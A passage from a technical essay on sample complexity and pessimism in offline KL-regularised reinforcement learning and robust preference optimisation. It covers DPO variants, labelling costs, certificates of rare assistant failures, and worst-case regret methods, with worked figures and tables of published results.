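In problems with several steps, the gap between greedy and pessimistic guarantees is much wider. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse two versions of Q-learning for episodes of H steps. The number of logged decisions each one needs is of order:

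- without pessimism: e^(H(H+1)/β) · H⁸SAC/(βε)
- with pessimism: H⁷SAC/(βε)

With H = 5 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 10 trillion.

The factor e^(H(H+1)/β) comes from comparing the learned policy's probabilities with those of the best policy. The comparison with k steps left contributes e^(2k/β), and these contributions are multiplied over all H steps. The pessimistic version keeps every estimated value below the true one, so errors can be measured directly under the best policy in the proof. Hao and colleagues prove no lower bound, so it isn't known whether greedy Q-learning can avoid a factor this large.

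Setting β to about H² would keep the factor small. But the reference policy would then already be within about 1/8 of the optimum, while the total reward can be as large as H. As Hao and colleagues point out, learning from data may then be unnecessary.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, finds the optimal dependence on the horizon for part of the range of β. The setting is a discounted problem with K state-action pairs, random transitions and an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ). When ε is small, every method needs at least on the order of

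KCH³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

samples. A pessimistic method with variance-based penalties matches this, up to logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H and the mix of logged decisions is fixed in advance. Its analysis starts from the same identity as the two-reply example, with KL now measured between distributions over whole sequences of states and actions.

A β of 1.4H is a strong enough penalty that, at any state, the best policy makes no action more than about twice as likely as the reference does. For weaker penalties, Liu proves a bound with H⁴ instead of H³, and recovers H³ only once the log contains enough records of each relevant decision. The extra factor of H may therefore come from the proof.

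Those bounds take C as given. If the reference policy produced the log, C can be very large, because small differences at each step add up along a path. Liu shows that an event with probability p under the best policy has a probability of at least

e^(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference. With β = 6H, an event that the best policy produces once in 100 episodes may appear only once in about 16,000 logged ones. This is enough to guarantee learning without any coverage assumption, but at β = 6H the guaranteed requirement grows as 1/ε² again. A lower bound shows that some increase in the exponent is unavoidable, though the proven increase is much smaller.

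### Is pessimism always necessary?

Greedy learning is optimal in Liu's setting when a simulator supplies equal numbers of samples for every decision, but it can fail on data from the reference policy when β is small. Liu's example resembles the earlier log with one familiar reply and a hundred untested ones, but has about n/H rare actions. The greedy learner puts at least half of its probability on the rare actions that did well on their only trial, and loses about 9 per cent of the largest possible reward on average. The pessimistic method's loss on the same problems shrinks to zero as n grows.

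That failure requires β to be below about H/35, and lower still for very large datasets. Liu states that it is unknown whether pessimism is needed at large β. It isn't needed for single replies, because the factor e^(2/β) in the greedy guarantee is then a modest constant. Over many steps, the existing greedy guarantee is too weak to show whether pessimism is needed, because the exponential factor of Hao and colleagues is still about 3 million with H = 20 and β = 1.4H. In one of Liu's simulations, with β = 8H, the greedy learner lost less than both pessimistic versions, but Liu did not design that test to expose greedy learning's weaknesses.

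Greedy learning has a better guarantee in some games. For cyclic preferences, one possible goal is the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred reply. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit the payoffs by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the fitted game, with a KL penalty on each player. Their error is the total amount the two players could gain by changing their policies, and it is at most of order

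(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni / n

times the logarithm of the number of candidate payoff functions. Earlier pessimistic methods had a rate of n^(-1/2), and the new bound has no exponential factor.

This requires the true payoff function to be among the candidates and the game to be zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. With the KL penalties, a small error in the payoffs moves the equilibrium only slightly. The zero-sum structure then cancels the errors that arise when both players depart from the true equilibrium, leaving only errors in which at least one player follows it.

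The data must cover those remaining cases, a condition called unilateral coverage, which C_uni measures. They must show how the equilibrium policy fares against every possible opponent, and so against every reply an opponent could give. This excludes the kind of data on which the greedy learner failed in the two-reply example, because a reply with a share of 1/n would make C_uni at least about n and the bound useless. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that no method can learn zero-sum games from a fixed dataset without unilateral coverage.

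## From rates to feedback budgets

The exponent in a rate determines how quickly labelling costs grow as the target error shrinks, and the constant scales those costs. Published exponents can help with planning, but published constants are too large to use because a developer who budgeted by them would have to buy billions or trillions of comparisons.

### The price of halving the error

Suppose a developer has 40,000 human comparisons, about the size of the open dataset released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). To halve the error, the developer would need 4 times as many labels (160,000) if the error shrinks as n^(-1/2). The factor rises to 16 (640,000 labels) at n^(-1/4), the rate in the original theorem for robust DPO, and to 32 (1.28 million labels) at n^(-1/5), the rate for the power divergence with k = 1.25.

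Estimates of the price of a label differ by a factor of about fifteen. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how to build a large preference dataset, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) divides the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples they produced, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 per sample. The table covers the whole range.

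| Rate | Labels for half the error | Cost of the extra labels | Labels for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(-1/2) | 160,000 | $12,000 to $186,000 | 4 million |
| n^(-1/4) | 640,000 | $60,000 to $930,000 | 400 million |
| n^(-1/5) | 1.28 million | $124,000 to $1.9 million | 4 billion |

Time can be a tighter limit than money. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At 3,000 a week, the extra labels in the first row would take 40 weeks, and those in the last row would take about eight years.

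A developer with a fixed budget can instead use the rates to calculate how much a given increase in data reduces the error. Quadrupling the data cuts the error by 50 per cent at a rate of n^(-1/2), by 29 per cent at n^(-1/4) and by 24 per cent at n^(-1/5).

These ratios don't depend on the constants, but they hold only if the error is already falling at the stated rate. On a developer's own problem, the error may fall faster than the minimax rate.

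### Why a published bound is not a budget

The theorem of Xu and colleagues for Wasserstein DPO gives explicit constants, so we can put numbers into it. Take β = 1, parameters of length at most B = 1, a coverage constant of κ = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. The bound then becomes

parameter error ≤ 111 · n^(-1/4)

An error of 0.1 requires about 1.5 × 10¹² comparisons, which would cost $150 billion even at ten cents each.

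With realistic amounts of data, the bound is uninformative. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so any bound above 2B = 2 is true without any data. The theorem gives 7.9 at 40,000 comparisons and 4.2 at 500,000, which is more pairs than received full human verification for Skywork-Reward-V2. The bound drops below 2 only at about 10 million comparisons. Skywork's total pool is larger than that, but software curated nearly all of it.

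The slow exponent accounts for only part of the 1.5 trillion, which is a product of four factors:

- 10,000 from the target error, as 1/0.1⁴
- 100 from coverage, as 1/κ²
- about 3,200 from the lowest curvature the logistic loss can have
- about 480 from the range of the loss and the confidence level

Ordinary DPO has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues also state a bound for it, with an n^(-1/2) rate. A coverage constant of 0.1 allows at most 40 features. With 40 features, the bound requires about 2.2 billion comparisons as its regularisation constant goes to zero.

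A large-sample calculation for the same 40 features gives a far smaller number. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all 40 directions, as they must be for κ to reach 0.1, maximum likelihood reaches an error of 0.1 with 95 per cent probability after roughly 230,000 comparisons. Most comparisons spread this way are close to ties, so their curvature is almost 0.25. The calculation uses this actual curvature, while the bound assigns every comparison the lowest possible value, 0.018.

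| Basis | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 | Cost at $0.10 to $1.55 each |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem for Wasserstein DPO | 1.5 trillion | $150 billion to $2.4 trillion |
| Theorem for ordinary DPO | 2.2 billion | $220 million to $3.4 billion |
| Large-sample calculation for ordinary DPO | 230,000 | $23,000 to $360,000 |

The first row is about 700 times the second, but both are loose upper bounds, so the ratio doesn't estimate how much extra feedback robustness requires. The table has no fourth row because no one has published a comparable large-sample figure for robust DPO. Even the last row assumes a log-linear model with known features, and a language model doesn't fit that description.

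### Certifying that a failure is rare

A developer can answer some safety questions without a theorem about parameters, such as whether an assistant fails on fewer than 1 per cent of requests. If the assistant fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent, this chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. So about 300 trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

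The developer may also want the certificate to hold if the mix of requests changes. A χ² ball with a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the failure rate from p to p + √(0.1·p(1 − p)). The raised rate stays below 1 per cent only if p is below about 0.084 per cent. Certifying that takes about 3,600 trials without a failure, twelve times as many as before.

Other ambiguity sets give very different answers.

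| Shift to guard against | Trials to certify below 1% | Trials to certify below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 |
| No request becomes more than 10 times as common | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| χ² radius 0.1 | 3,600 | 306,000 |
| KL radius 0.05 | 120,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total variation radius 0.1 | impossible | impossible |

For small shifts, a KL radius of 0.05 is about equal to a χ² radius of 0.1, yet the KL ball requires more than thirty times as many trials in the first column and an impractically large number in the second. Under total variation, the adversary can add ten percentage points to any failure rate above zero, and no finite number of trials can show that the rate is exactly zero.

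A χ² radius of 0.1 does not allow a large shift. If 5 per cent of requests concern medicine, that share can rise to about 12 per cent. The earlier example, in which the share rises to 20 per cent, needs a radius of about 0.47 and about 15,000 trials.

The trial counts also assume that the assistant never fails during the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent meets the standard for the χ² certificate, but it would complete 3,600 trials without a failure only about 17 per cent of the time. A developer who expects occasional failures has to plan a longer test that allows for them.

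### What the language-model experiments measured

Theory leaves us so unsure how much extra feedback robustness requires in practice that experiments would be valuable. Three groups have trained language models with robust preference objectives and compared them with models trained in the ordinary way.

Xu and colleagues took prompts from a public dataset, generated ten answers to each, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They trained Llama models of three sizes on these pairs and tested them on a public leaderboard. The table shows some of the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Where it gives a range, the scores come from different settings of the robustness parameter.

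| Model size | Task | DPO | KL DPO | Wasserstein DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Following instructions | 0.48 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Following instructions | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 8 billion | Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.72 to 0.75 | not reported |
| 8 billion | Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.22 to 0.24 | not reported |
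| 8 billion | Multistep reasoning | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.36 | not reported |

The gains in following instructions are large and consistent. The mathematics result for the 8-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret, because ordinary DPO scored lower with that model than with the two smaller ones. Part of the gain may come from robust training avoiding whatever caused that low score. The loss of 8 to 10 points in multistep reasoning is as large as some of the gains.

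The leaderboard also doesn't measure preferences, so it tests robustness to a preference shift only indirectly. In a smaller, more direct test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text and evaluated it as the reward moved towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the preferences moved away from it, while both robust versions stayed stable.

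The algorithms in the experiments approximate the objectives in the theorems. The one for Wasserstein DPO adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. The result cited to justify this penalty applies when the radius shrinks as n^(-1/2), but the theorem keeps the radius fixed. So even a perfect measurement of this algorithm's error would not directly test the theorem.

Mandal and colleagues used total variation sets with a two-billion-parameter model and 400,000 preference pairs. They varied the radius of the sets, and three of their measures show the effect. One is a reward model's average percentage accuracy on a benchmark. The other two are a DPO policy's accuracy on the training distribution and on MT-Bench, a dataset from a different source.

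| Radius | Reward model | DPO, training distribution | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

At a radius of 0.2, the reward model's gain was about the size of the standard errors, although its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 66.8 to 71.4. At 0.4, the model lost more than eleven points. But 0.4 was the best radius tried for DPO on MT-Bench, so a developer can't choose a radius on one kind of model and reuse it on another.

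In the middle column, accuracy on the original distribution rose all the way to a radius of 1, where the adversary can put all its weight on the worst comparison in each batch. This is the strangest result, because protection against shift should lower that accuracy. Robust training may have helped for some other reason, such as concentrating on comparisons the model still got wrong.

The third method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only the labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues for this restriction on the grounds that a developer controls the prompts and answers but not the noise in people's judgements. If a fraction q of labellers prefer the first answer, the adversary may move q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), in whichever direction increases the model's loss more. With ρ = 0.1, a 70 per cent preference can fall to 55.5 per cent,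 while a unanimous one doesn't change. This penalises confident predictions where labellers disagree.

Because the adversary can't make any prompt more common, rare prompts can't dominate the loss. But the method requires the value of q. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, it reduces exactly to ordinary DPO, so a developer who relies on human labels has to pay for several votes on each pair or smooth the labels by hand. A small sample of votes can also miss disagreement. If 5 per cent of people dissent, ten votes are unanimous 60 per cent of the time, and the penalty on that pair is then zero.

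Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on 60,000 comparisons after flipping a share of the labels. These are the win rates, in per cent, according to a reward model:

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

When 60 per cent of labels are wrong, on average they favour the worse response, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. At 30 per cent, a more plausible level, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead. Ordinary DPO also beat every version of DPO-PRO on clean labels when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

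In a second test, models wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make only a few calls a week. With clean labels, DPO won 55 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35 per cent. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, DPO won 45 per cent and DPO-PRO won 64 per cent. It is hard to explain why noise would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so these numbers are probably quite unstable.

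The three groups' main experiments can't measure a rate, because they vary the model, the radius, the noise or the test but don't systematically vary the number of comparisons. To tell n^(-1/2) from n^(-1/4), a developer could train on 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 320,000 comparisons with a fixed radius and measure the distance to the best robust solution. That distance would fall by a factor of 8 at the n^(-1/2) rate and 2.8 at the n^(-1/4) rate. Leaderboard scores and win rates wouldn't be enough, because they don't measure it.

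### More labels or better-placed ones

The simplest way to spend a budget is to buy more labels of the same kind. This works only if the labels come from the right people and requests, since extra data can't correct a mismatch. It can also fail when the labels are poor. For Skywork-Reward-V2, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set gave almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs helped steadily.

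*Human or Synthetic?* reports that labels from a model cost one to two cents per pair, including the cost of generating the answers, so one human label costs as much as 67 to 152 synthetic ones. A larger n reduces the error in estimating what the labelling model prefers. If that differs from what people prefer, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong answer, and a sampling-pessimistic learner becomes less cautious as its data grow.

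Choosing which pairs of answers to label can save more. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, though for an ordinary objective. For each prompt, their nine-billion-parameter model generates 16 answers, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. The researchers get a label for the pair where the predictions disagree most, then update the model before moving on. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. At the prices above, the labels saved would cost between $18,000 and $279,000.

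They also project that a million labels would achieve what offline training would need a billion to match. A billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 prompts they trained on, so the projection depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The labels came from a reward model that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and real people may be less consistent.

Another approach is to have a model label all the data and ask people to correct selected labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that on two datasets, this beat training on the full set of human labels, with people labelling only 6 to 7 per cent of the data. The method also cleans the data before training, so the two approaches differ in more than the number of human labels.

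Both approaches depend on accurate estimates of the learner's uncertainty. If all 100 networks make the same mistake about medical requests, their predictions agree and the method will not prioritize those requests for labeling. The requests it selects are also not a random sample, so they can't count as trials in the rare-failure calculation. A developer who wants that certificate has to set aside part of the budget for randomly drawn tests.

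### Guarding against fewer shifts

A smaller ambiguity set can reduce the number of trials needed by more than a better algorithm can, provided the developer knows what might change. Suppose only the balance between medical and other requests might change. The developer can then test the two groups separately. If there are no failures in about 370 trials of each group, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that both failure rates are below 1 per cent, and therefore that the rate for any mixture of the two is too. This takes about 740 trials, compared with 15,000 for the χ² ball that covers a rise in medical requests to 20 per cent.

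The smaller set even covers a bigger change in the balance of requests, since medicine could rise to 100 per cent. It offers no protection if the content of the medical requests changes, for example from questions about doses to questions about overdoses, whereas the χ² ball covers some such changes. DPO-PRO similarly gives up all protection against new prompts in return for a simple loss function. In both cases, too little pessimism means that the guarantee does not cover the shift that happens, because that shift is outside the set.

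### Worst-case regret

Another way to make a robust learner less cautious is to have the adversary maximise the learner's regret instead of minimising its value. A policy's regret under a reward function is the value of the best policy for that reward function minus the policy's own value. The learner then minimises its largest regret over the ambiguity set.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to the rewards of possible answers. For each prompt, the adversary can change the estimated rewards r̂ᵢ by a total of at most δ. If the policy gives answer i with probability πᵢ, the two robust learners maximise

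- worst-case value: (average of r̂ under π) − δ · (largest πᵢ)
- worst-case regret: (average of r̂ under π) − (largest value of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)

Suppose two replies have estimated rewards of 1 and 0.5, and δ = 1. The value learner gives each reply half the time because its penalty, which depends only on how concentrated the policy is, outweighs the difference in reward. The regret learner gives the better-rated reply 75 per cent of the time. If the estimates are right, its average reward is 0.875, compared with 0.75 for the value learner. But its guaranteed value is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the value learner.

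Wang and colleagues prove that the regret learner does at least as well as the value learner whenever the estimated rewards rank all the answers correctly. This is a strong assumption, since a developer who was sure of the ranking would use the top answer. Their general bound is proportional to the error in the rewards and has no rate in n, so it doesn't show that the regret learner needs fewer labels.

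They tested the method by training a half-billion-parameter model against one reward model and scoring it with another. The table gives the largest improvement each method reached during training.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a radius that grows during training | 1.43 |
| GRPO (ordinary training) | 1.27 |
| PPO (ordinary training) | 1.20 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
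| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The worst-case value method did much worse than using no robustness, which is evidence that excessive pessimism can hurt performance in practice. The simpler regret method also fell slightly below both ordinary methods, so the lead depends on the refinements as well as on regret. No person judged the answers, and the second reward model was also used to choose the settings.

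Minimizing worst-case regret can remove too much caution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows that for smooth losses with a single optimum, a small radius δ typically moves the value-robust solution by an amount proportional to δ, while the regret-robust solution moves by much less. For strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of order 2 or more, the regret-robust solution doesn't move at any radius, so a developer could use the robust method and get the same result as ordinary training. Where the two do differ, computing the regret can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known.

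Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, warn that regret can produce decisions more optimistic than those from ordinary training. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the extra optimism is sometimes right. A shop that buys a newspaper for 0.1 and sells it for 2 loses little by ordering too many and a lot by ordering too few, so greater uncertainty about demand is a reason to order more.

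The same reasoning is harder to accept when the decision concerns medical advice. After 20 comparisons in the opening example, the reward for a direct answer could be anywhere from 0.9 lower to 2.2 higher than the reward for a clarifying question, so the value learner keeps asking clarifying questions. Always asking has a possible regret of 2.2, compared with only 0.9 for always answering directly. The regret learner balances the two by answering directly 71 per cent of the time. It gives equal weight to a missed benefit and a harm of the same size, so a developer who considers harm worse has to build that into the rewards before training.
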